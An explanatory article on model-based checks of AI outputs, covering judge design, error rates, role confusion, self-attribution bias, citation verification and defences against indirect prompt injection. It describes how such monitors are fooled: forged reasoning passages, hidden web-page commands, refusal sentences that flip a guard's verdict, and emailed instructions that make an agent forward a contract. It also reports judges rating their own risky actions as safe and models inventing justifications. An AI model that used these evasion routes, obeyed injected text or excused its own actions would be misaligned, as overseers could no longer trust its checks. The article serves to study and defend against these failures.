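# Model-based checks on AI outputs: wrong attribution, wrong scores and what a safe verdict guarantees

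## How a model-based output check works

An output check examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether the system may release it or act on it. Chat services run these checks on answers, and coding agents (language models that run commands on a user's computer) run them on commands before execution. In a model-based check, a second model, called the judge, examines the output. The judge may be a general language model given written instructions or a classifier trained for the purpose. The verdict is the check's final label for an output, such as safe or unsafe.

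A verdict only has meaning relative to a policy, which states what the operator will not allow. For example, an assistant might answer questions about a painkiller from the leaflet in the packet. The leaflet allows adults one or two 200 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than six tablets in 24 hours. The operator's policy is that the check must block any dose the leaflet does not support.

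### Why the judge is a model

This policy is hard to enforce with a fixed rule because it concerns what an answer tells a person to do, which can be worded in unlimited ways. For example, a rule that blocks any figure above 400 followed by "mg" would pass "take another four if it still hurts at lunchtime", which doesn't mention milligrams, and would block "never take 800 mg at once", which is sound advice.

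Harmful text is harder to detect in specialised fields because it often looks routine. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of the same name for medical, financial and legal text. One of the paper's examples is an orderly set of instructions for giving an intravenous nutrition solution as an enema. The wording isn't alarming, so a reader has to know what the solution is for to recognise the danger. General-purpose judges miss such cases too. On the paper's expert-labelled test set, ExpGuard beat WildGuard, a widely used general judge, by up to 15.3% at classifying responses.

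Fixed rules have an advantage over learned judges where the criterion is exact. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 checks on robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* and found that rules can give strong, sometimes formal, guarantees, but only where the criteria and the measurements behind them represent the task accurately. A learned judge covers far more situations, but its reliability depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data. A sensible medication check might use arithmetic for the daily maximum and a judge for the rest.

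People can also read outputs for meaning, but the volume makes this difficult. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study in which a research vendor swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very wide, even allowing for the fact that this was a company's test of its own product and that the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code.

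### From output to release

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the material being assessed, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples, history) and R is the result. In an output check, X is usually a single output. R still has to be turned into a verdict, and a good deal of ordinary software runs before and after the judge.

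That software first assembles X and C into one input. In the protocol of *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a system message assigns the judge its role and sets the output format. The written policy and the conversation follow, each enclosed in its own delimiter tags, and the judge is instructed to treat everything inside the tags as data. The medication check would need the policy, the leaflet, the user's question and the draft answer. Without the leaflet, the judge could only compare a dose with what it learned in training.

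The judge then reads this input and returns a score or text. A classifier typically returns a number that estimates how likely the output is to be unsafe. A prompted language model writes an answer. In the same protocol, that answer is a machine-readable record with a short reason, a 0 or 1 for harmful intent, a 0 or 1 for harmful content, and a confidence from 1 to 5.

Next, code turns the result into a verdict. If the result is a number, the code compares it with a threshold, and an output that scores at or above the threshold counts as unsafe. If the result is text, the code extracts the fields and combines them. In the labelling protocol, a 1 for either intent or content is enough for an unsafe verdict, and the confidence is not used. Whether a high score means safe or unsafe is a convention. *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses several classifiers, each of which reads a different layer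 of the model that wrote the text. A score above the threshold means safe, and the text is released if more than half of the classifiers score it as safe. If an engineer connected these classifiers to software that treats high scores as unsafe, the software would release the outputs the classifiers were meant to stop.

Finally, a release step acts on the verdict. It can withhold the answer, substitute a refusal, ask for another attempt or call in a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now uses a separate reviewing agent to replace user approval when the main agent tries to cross the boundary of its restricted workspace. According to OpenAI's documentation, an approved action runs, while a denial comes with an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask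 the user. The judge itself does not enforce any of these responses. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable judges, OpenAI leaves developers to decide how, if at all, to use the judges' conclusions.

### Prompted judges, guard classifiers and exchange classifiers

Judges differ in where they get the policy and in how much of the conversation they read.

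A prompted judge receives the policy as text each time it runs. A current example is the check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has been the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans since August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of writing, working from a fixed template with three slots that users can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The judge first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block. It processes the same input again, with written reasoning, only if the answer is yes. Before the judge runs, the software removes the agent's prose and tool results from the input, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can sway the verdict. As a result, if the agent names a job to cancel that the user never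 mentioned, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

A trained guard classifier learns most of its policy from labelled examples. OpenAI notes that the classifiers behind its public Moderation API are never given the policy and have to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier. But the classifier is fast, and OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a judge that reasons from the written policy.

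Many newer guards mix the two approaches. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) traces the pattern to Llama Guard, a 2023 model that was fine-tuned for safety labelling but also reads a replaceable list of hazards in its prompt. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such guard, which anyone can deploy. Its prompt contains the categories and the dialogue, and it returns safe, controversial or unsafe, along with the type of harm. How it separates safe from unsafe content also depends partly on its 1.19 million training examples. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples in training, the model changed its label for some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

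How much of the conversation the judge reads matters because a harmful answer can look harmless on its own. For example, "Yes, that's fine" is a safe reply to many questions, but not to "Can I take five tablets at once?" Attackers exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for hydrochloric acid disguised as a riddle about "winter's breath". The model answers in the same imagery, so a judge that reads only the answer sees only a riddle. The paper's solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request and repeats its assessment as the response grows.

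In tests where people tried to extract weapons-related information, the older pair of separate input and output classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half as high, but that rate is based on only 2 failures, and the two systems protected different models.

Running a large judge over every exchange is expensive, so the version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations, which costs almost nothing because the model has computed those activations already. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two raw scores:

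z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

On a month of real traffic the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

A judge that reads the prompt as well as the response may base its verdict on the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) argues that the verdict should rest on the response, not on features of the prompt that happen to appear with unsafe examples in training. For example, a judge that reacts to a frightened question about an overdose will block the answer even if it is correct.

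### Naming the errors

Setting the verdict against what the policy really implies gives four possible outcomes.

| | Output is unsafe under the policy | Output is safe under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: unsafe (positive) | Correct block (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| Verdict: safe (negative) | False safe verdict (false negative) | Correct release (true negative) |

Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the check flags, or correct blocks divided by the left-hand column total. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the check flags, or false alarms divided by the right-hand column total. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, or correct blocks divided by the top row total.

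"Positive" always means "flagged as unsafe" here, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Papers on reward checking, where a judge grades a model's outputs so that training can reinforce the good ones, tend to use the word in the opposite sense. Their "false positive" is an output the judge wrongly accepted, which is a false safe verdict in the table above. Usage also varies within the safety literature. The Qwen Team, for example, calls its safe training prompts positive.

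Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) report fairly typical figures in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Measured against human experts on the rules of the gaming platform Roblox, the language model GPT-4o had a recall of 90.36%, a false-alarm rate of 9.34% and an F1 score of 85.61%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so precision was about 81%. Precision falls as unsafe outputs become rarer, so the 81% holds only for a test set with a similar share of violations (about three in ten, on these figures).

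Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases false safe verdicts. Prompted judges have no numerical threshold, but their instructions can have the same effect. The first stage of the Claude Code check is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic found that it stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough estimates because they come from only 52 cases, but the direction of the change is clear enough. Anthropic could accept this trade-off partly because users who had switched off permission requests would otherwise have had no check at all.

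The Qwen Team's judge has a middle label, "controversial", that lets the operator choose where to draw the line between safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, without any change to the judge. For the largest model, strict mode had the higher F1 score on the SafeRLHF set of responses (70.5 against 64.2) and loose mode had the higher score on XSTest (93.7 against 92.1), because the people who labelled those sets drew the line in different places.

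A check's flag rate, the share of all traffic it flags, is easy to confuse with these measures. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their two-stage system. This includes both correct blocks and false alarms, the whole top row of the table, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The flag rate doesn't measure misses. To find those, they relied on people attacking the system.

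### Where the medication check can fail

Suppose a user writes that a friend takes four tablets at a time, and the assistant replies that four tablets is the recommended dose. The judge finds "four tablets" in its input and mistakes the user's remark about the friend for part of the leaflet. This is misattribution, an error about who produced a text, which source supports a claim or what caused an action.

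The judge can also make a scoring error, which means it identifies every source correctly but returns the wrong label. For example, an answer that recommends two tablets every four hours stays within the limits for single dose and interval, but it adds up to twelve tablets in 24 hours, double the daily limit. A judge that doesn't calculate the total will pass this answer.

Either kind of mistake is more serious when somebody can cause it deliberately. If the judge tends to pass answers that contain the words "as stated in section 3 of the leaflet", a user who discovers this can ask the assistant to include them. The error is exploitable because it depends on a feature that whoever produces the text can learn to add.

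A check can also fail because of how the software handles it, even if the judge makes no mistake. The software might check a draft but send a later revision, or treat a missing reply from the judge as a verdict of safe. Some outputs may never reach the judge. Claude Code users can write standing rules that allow whole classes of command, and Anthropic disables the broadest of these in auto mode because they would let commands bypass the check.

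Verdict correctness means that the verdict follows from applying the policy to the output. Verdict integrity means that the declared check ran on the actual output, and that the release step received the verdict unaltered and followed it. Attestation, a signed record of what ran, can help establish integrity but not correctness.

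## Mistaking who said something

A judge reads the policy, the user's request and the assistant's answer as one continuous text, and has to work out who wrote which part. The clues, which usually agree, include the tags around each part, its position (the policy tends to come first and the answer last) and its style (a leaflet doesn't read like a message from a worried user).

A judge that mistakes who said something can pass an unsafe answer or flag a safe one. For example, if it mistakes the user's remark about a friend taking four tablets for part of the leaflet, it can pass an unsafe dose. If the assistant replies that four is too many, the judge can raise a false alarm by attributing the friend's dose to the assistant.

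### Role labels and style

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies how language models internally represent the source of a text. Chat models receive text inside tags that mark its role as system (the operator's instructions), user, reasoning (the model's own working), assistant, or tool (outside material such as a web page). The tags also signal how much authority the text has. A model should follow a user's instruction but treat an instruction on a web page only as information.

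In ordinary conversations, tags and style go together, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn either one. To separate them, the researchers took passages of general web text and wrapped each passage in all five tags in turn. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict the tag around each token (a word or part of a word). The wording was identical under every tag, so the probe could only learn what the tags did to the activations. For a token t with activation h_t, the probe gives a probability for each role, such as

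CoTness(t) = P(reasoning role | h_t)

where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. Userness and Toolness are the equivalent probabilities for user and tool text.

The first test used a short conversation about gardening, read by gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the reasoning passages averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's answers 5%. With every tag removed, the reasoning passages still averaged 83%. The researchers then wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, so that label and style conflicted. The reasoning passages stayed at 85% CoTness and had only 2% Userness. The probe was trained only on tags but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents the two in much the same way and that style has the stronger effect.

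The pattern held in 200 real conversations and four models. Text in a user's style kept a Userness of 76–88% even inside tool tags, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%. The later system text appeared, the lower the probe scored it as system text, and inserting fresh system tags made no difference.

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and it affected what the models did. The researchers added a forged passage to each of 313 harmful requests. The passage imitated the target model's reasoning and argued for complying. Without the forgery, the models complied with at most 4% of requests. With it, the GPT-5 models complied with 17–52%, and o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models with more than 80%. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. But when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the imitated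 style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate test, agents summarised web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest Userness and 70% when it had the highest.

These results all come from models that answer requests or act as agents, not from judges, so applying them to output checks is an inference. It is a fairly natural inference because a prompted judge is usually the same kind of model. The tags around the request and answer it checks may also be ordinary text inside a single message, without the special training behind real role tags. But a judge can sometimes reach the right verdict without knowing who said something, as when a dose of four tablets exceeds the limit regardless of who suggested it. Larger judges may also separate roles better than the models probed, which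 were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters).

If judges do share the weakness, they will tend to wrongly judge answers safe when they sound like the policy or the leaflet, because the judges give that text authority it doesn't have. They will also tend to raise false alarms when user text sounds like an assistant's answer.

### When a model checks its own work

A judge can also infer from an output's position in the conversation that it wrote that output. This happens when a coding agent writes a patch (a change to a program) and then reviews it in the same conversation before anybody merges it. Asking for the review as a follow-up question is easy to implement, and it saves money because the model can reuse earlier computation.

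*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models rate an item differently when it is presented as their own work. In the neutral condition, the model saw a patch or action in a new conversation, inside the user's message. In one self-attributed condition, the same item appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the other, the model produced the item and rated it in a single reply. The researchers also varied whether the item had really been written by the rating model, another model or a person.

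The most direct test of accuracy used patches for real software problems, where the project's tests show whether a patch works. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 when the model rated its own patches in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier reply and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one go. At 0.89, the model puts about one pair in nine in the wrong order, compared with one in a hundred at 0.99. Its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, so a higher threshold would not fully correct the problem.

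The effect was also large in security tests. The researchers planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, and kept the patches where this worked. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the judge had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral condition, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, so the error tends strongly towards false safe verdicts. However, it did not appear for every model in every setting, and the tasks were much shorter than a real agent's working session.

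The judge is usually right about who wrote the patch here, but it wrongly lets authorship change the score. Telling the judge who wrote the patch had little effect. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the judge itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving one model more room to reason didn't consistently help either.

Self-attribution bias is easy to miss in testing because developers often validate a judge on a fixed collection of outputs, most of them written by other models or by people. In the patch experiment, AUROC was still 0.99 when the judge rated another model's patches as though they were its own earlier replies. This comparison is imperfect because the paper's plot shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, so the two conditions use different judges. However, a grid of model pairs supports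 the same conclusion, with the bias concentrated where judge and author were the same model.

A developer might find that the judge almost never gives another model's failing patches 7 out of 10 or more, and set the check to approve anything from 7 upwards. If the judge then rates its own failing patches a point or two higher, some of them will pass. The developer could not have seen this in the test, because it included none of the judge's own patches.

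### Harm in the request and harm in the response

Harmless answers to harmful requests are common, so a judge that reacts to the request rather than the answer can raise many false alarms. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and obtained 41,944 prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the responses complied with a malicious intent. (A Gemini model labelled the responses and agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 93% of a sample.) Part of the gap arises because two of the four prompt collections use "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful.

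The researchers also tested existing guard classifiers on the full pairs. Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.174, so more than four in five of the responses it flagged were safe under the paper's labels. WildGuard's precision was 0.501. Because harmful responses were rare, these figures imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 8% of the safe responses and WildGuard about 3%. Some of these false alarms may come from blaming the assistant for the request, but Mishra and colleagues point out that the guards had learned different definitions of harm.

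After further training on the paper's own labels, four of the five classifiers still caught 59–67% of harmful responses when they saw only the prompt, although slightly more than half of the responses they flagged were safe. The request therefore helps predict whether a response is harmful, and a judge that relies on it can do reasonably well on average but still fail when a good assistant refuses a harmful request. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, performed close to chance without the response and better than the other four with it (precision 0.749, recall 0.876), so training can teach a judge to rely on what the assistant wrote.

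Refusals are a hard case because a clear refusal often has to name what it is refusing. "I can't tell you to take four tablets at once" contains the forbidden dose. The closest measurement of this problem comes from research on counterspeech, which quotes hateful or false claims in order to rebut them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that GPT-4 mistook mentions of such claims for uses in 20.00% of hate-speech cases and 23.44% of misinformation cases. This confusion also caused false alarms in moderation. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 28.31% of the counterspeech whose purpose it had misread, compared with 14.44% of the rest. These are old models and the texts were not chatbot refusals, so the rates may not apply to current judges.

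Judges make errors in both directions when an answer refuses and then offers something else. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a judge that counted answers as compliance when they refused and then added generic suggestions. On a test for needless refusals, that judge's agreement with human annotators was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard scored 0.60, and a judge adapted to the task scored 0.81. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports the reverse problem. An off-the-shelf refusal judge counted answers as refusals when they declined and then gave general information about the harmful topic, so the researchers had to rewrite its instructions. The policy has to define when the extra material is harmless advice and when it is part of what the user wanted.

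Some judges treat refusal wording itself as a sign of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled unharmful. They inserted a refusal sentence at the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.72% of the harmful responses, or more than half of those it had originally caught. Three control sentences, such as one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.71%. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help, changed their verdicts about 5% of the time, close to their control rates. WildGuard gave false safe verdicts because it had learned to associate an apology with safety, not because it mistook who wrote the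 harmful text.

### Quotation and translation

The assistant can also output harmful text that the user supplied. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on ordinary tasks, such as translating, polishing or summarising, using 1,357 harmful passages. Translation produced a harmful response 51.2% of the time on average. This figure measures the behaviour of the translating models and depends on OpenAI's Moderation API, which labelled the responses.

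The paper tested judges on a sample of 600 responses labelled by people. The best, including Llama Guard 3 and the Moderation API, were about 80% accurate, but that figure doesn't show how many of their errors were false safe verdicts. When the researchers surrounded harmful passages with longer harmless text, detection rates for four safeguards fell by at least 25 percentage points, so they missed more of the harmful passages.

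Whether a faithful translation is unsafe depends on the policy. In an example from *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses warnings about it, and the assistant translates it without comment. The reference label is unsafe because the answer contains no warning or correction. One judge, MD-Judge, also labeled the answer unsafe, while another, YuFeng-XGuard, labeled it safe. Under the benchmark's policy this is a false safe verdict, but many people would expect a translator to translate the sentence without comment. *LLMs for Translation* (2025) calls it debatable whether translating harmful language counts as merely mentioning it.

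*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes two moderation criteria that treat quotation differently. One concerns the author's harmful intention and exempts quotation, criticism and reporting. The other concerns usable help, such as concrete methods or steps, and applies to anything in the text, quoted or not. An insult loses much of its force when a historian quotes it, but weapon-making instructions are just as usable in translation, and the professional code that Chu and colleagues cite requires translators to refuse such material. A judge that excuses all quoted text will therefore pass some dangerous instructions, while one that ignores quotation will block historians and journalists who quote harmful statements.

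Repetition without a purpose is harder to classify. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes a model that answered a prompt by repeating it almost word for word, with one extra comma. The user chose the words, but the assistant output them without rejecting the content or adding to it. An operator who wants to block such echoes has to write that into the policy.

### How well the remedies work

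One remedy is to give the judge separate fields for request and response and tell it to assess only the response. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used such a prompt, which told the judge to count only information the assistant had supplied. On 624 examples that the researchers had reviewed, the judge wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe responses (2.3%) and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones (0.8%). These are good results, but the paper doesn't compare the prompt with a version that lacks the instruction, so the instruction may have contributed little to them. Separate fields may also not be enough, since labels did little to counter a strong style in the work on role confusion. Ye and colleagues suggest comparing the role a text should have with the role a probe detects, but they leave this to future research.

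Training can reinforce the separation between prompt and response. ExpGuard, the specialist judge from Choi and colleagues, labels a prompt and its response separately, and its training data includes both refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts. This should make it harder to infer the response's label from the prompt. ExpGuard's F1 score was almost the same for responses (92.7%) as for prompts (93.3%), while WildGuard's was seven points lower for responses. But ExpGuard's specialist knowledge could explain much of this difference. Removing the prompt from the judge's input would prevent the judge from blaming the assistant for the user's request, but it would also let through the disguised answers that exchange classifiers were built to catch.

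Hiding the author's name probably does little for self-checks, since stating it in the prompt made little difference. The evidence for moving the output into a new conversation is much stronger. In a comparison by Khullar and colleagues, using the same model and the same kind of patches, the new conversation restored an AUROC of 0.99. This takes some extra computation because the judge has to read the material again. Developers who keep the follow-up format should test it on outputs the model has just written.

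Using a different model as judge also avoids most of the bias, but it adds little where a new conversation already brings AUROC to 0.99. The choice of model also matters. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) had several models judge whether their own answers to harmful requests were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all of their own answers as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5, the outside judge that agreed best with people, did not. But smaller open models were weak or inconsistent judges in the same study, and one model's verdicts correlated negatively with people's. A different judge may also make many of the same mistakes as the model it replaces.

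## Mistaking where a claim or an action came from

Output checks use models to decide whether a source supports a claim and what caused an action. For example, an assistant may cite a leaflet for a dose the leaflet doesn't support, or an agent may send a payment that its user never requested because of a line in an email. A model judging these cases can know exactly who wrote each sentence and still be wrong about the claim's support or the action's cause.

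### From an answer to a supported claim

A citation check usually splits the answer into separate claims, finds the source passage relevant to each one, and has the judge decide whether the passage supports the claim. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong verdict.

Suppose the assistant writes "You can take two tablets at a time and up to eight a day" and cites the leaflet. If the check treats this as one claim, the judge may find the two-tablet dose in the leaflet and pass the whole sentence, including the unsupported eight-tablet limit. Splitting a sentence into claims that are too small can also cause errors. "Two tablets every four hours, stopping at six" is correct, but the fragment "two tablets every four hours" breaks the daily limit on its own, so the judge will wrongly flag it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models back up clinical claims with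 quotes, includes a "partially supported" label, so a half-supported claim doesn't have to count as a pass or a failure.

The next step can go wrong if the check retrieves too little of the source. A judge that sees only the first lines of the leaflet may miss the daily limit and so flag a correct answer of six tablets. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that cutting passages off at a fixed length raised the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold. They also tested a keyword search on 1,375 questions about research papers. It ranked the right passage first for 69% of questions and in the top five for 87%. For the quarter of questions whose answers shared the fewest words with the right passage, it ranked that passage first only 31% of the time.

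Even with the right passage, the judge can mistake a shared topic for support. "Take six tablets" resembles "no more than six tablets in 24 hours", but the leaflet doesn't allow taking six at once. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a textbook page that defines it as an infinite one. The six models that set the study's reference labels often disagreed about whether a source was relevant when it matched the claim's topic but not its facts.

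### Existence, support and truth

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or supports the claim but is wrong.

Ordinary software can usually determine whether a source exists by looking it up in a database. This is safer than asking a model, because the citation's presence may affect the model's answer. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised hallucination rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. The models weren't acting as output checks, but a judge built on a similar model could be affected in the same way.

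Even when a judge correctly finds that a source supports a claim, the claim may be false. If the manufacturer has lowered the daily limit since printing the leaflet, an answer that repeats the old limit is supported but wrong. The medication check would be correct to release it, because its policy only concerns the leaflet. Goo and colleagues ran one of their judges on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions labelled by whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. Its verdicts agreed with those labels barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02). They consider this the intended result, since they built the judge to assess support and not conclusions.

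A legal authority may be real and accurately described but still not apply to the case at hand. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, therefore scores existence, fidelity and applicability separately. Its judge's labels agreed well with an expert's (overall kappa 0.82).

### How accurate citation judges are

Errors are hardest to catch when the source is real and on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered citations from US court opinions and legal briefs so that some pointed to an unrelated case and others to the wrong page of the right case. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the proposition. They caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models were given the text of the cited page, so they failed at judging support, not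 at finding the passage.

In one example, the proposition was that statements must be analysed in context, and the substituted page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a made-up sentence about context, which it attributed to the page. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined had an invented justification like this. When the proposition included a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page in 92% of GPT-5's misses. A text search would have flagged these misses, but it would also flag genuine quotations that a lawyer had shortened or altered with brackets.

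Verma also told the models to check for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. GPT-5 then caught 69% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 17%. Every other model showed the same trade-off. More capable models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rate on opinions (4%) but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages, more than any other model. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because legal analysts disagreed with the labels on 12–16% of a small sample, and an altered citation can still support the proposition by chance.

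Other judges err mostly in the opposite direction. Goo and colleagues compared five judges on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Judge | Unsupported claims passed (miss rate) | Supported claims flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% |

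The measured share of unsupported citations depends heavily on the choice of judge. It ranged from about 3% to about 18% on identical answers from research assistants. Much of this variation comes from the judges' different thresholds for calling a claim supported. The three judges that returned a continuous score had nearly the same AUROC (0.87 to 0.90), so they were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, 60–80% of the citations that one judge flagged were supported according to another.

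Two studies had better results. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed only one. A second, more lenient annotator thought that 12 of the claims GPT-5.2 had flagged were supported. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of 70 pairs, and the judge was stricter in every disagreement. Both studies used small samples, chosen partly by the verdicts of a judge under test. Their claims also came from actual model outputs, whereas Verma created near misses on purpose. A judge may do well on typical unsupported claims and still miss those where the source is almost right.

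### What caused an agent's action

An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions hidden in them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and role confusion helps to explain why it works. A check on the agent's actions has to determine whether a proposed action came from the user's request or from untrusted text.

Asking an agent why it is about to take an action is unreliable. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's influence can invent a justification. An alternative is to change what the agent has read and see whether it would still take the action.

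The simplest version is attribution by removal. The check deletes one segment X from the context C and recomputes the probability of the proposed action Y. The influence of X is the drop in log probability:

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The check then compares the influence of each untrusted segment with that of the user's request. If an untrusted segment has more influence, it is the more likely cause.

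Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise two emails, and the agent proposes to forward the user's tenancy contract to a stranger. The table gives invented probabilities for that action and their natural logarithms. In the first case, only email A contains an instruction to forward the contract, and in the second, both emails do.

| Text removed | Only A has the instruction: probability | Influence | Both have it: probability | Influence |
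|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | – |
| User's request | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Email A | 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Email B | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Both emails | 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.01 | 4.38 |

The test works in the first case because removing email A almost eliminates the action, while removing the user's request barely changes it. In the second case, either email alone is enough to cause the action, so removing just one changes little. The user's request then appears to have more influence than either email, and the check attributes the action to the user. The check finds the cause only if it removes both emails together.

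The error depends on how email A's effect compares with the influence of the user's request. If the request had no influence, even the small effect of email A would exceed it and the check would flag the email. Testing segments in groups takes far more computation. Twenty segments need 20 single removals but 190 removals of pairs, and an attacker could get around pair removal by using three copies.

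### Removing one segment at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, turned this test into a working defence. It runs whenever an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, after reading untrusted text. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, estimates the probabilities, because many commercial models don't reveal theirs. The software divides each influence score by the length of the proposed action and flags every untrusted segment S for which

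Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a safety margin. At τ = 0, a segment needs more influence than the request before the software flags it. A larger τ flags more segments.

CausalArmor has another model remove the instructions from the flagged segments, hides any reasoning the agent wrote after reading those segments, and then has the agent choose again, rather than simply blocking the action. The reasoning is hidden because the agent may already have included the attacker's instruction in its plan. Without hiding the reasoning, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

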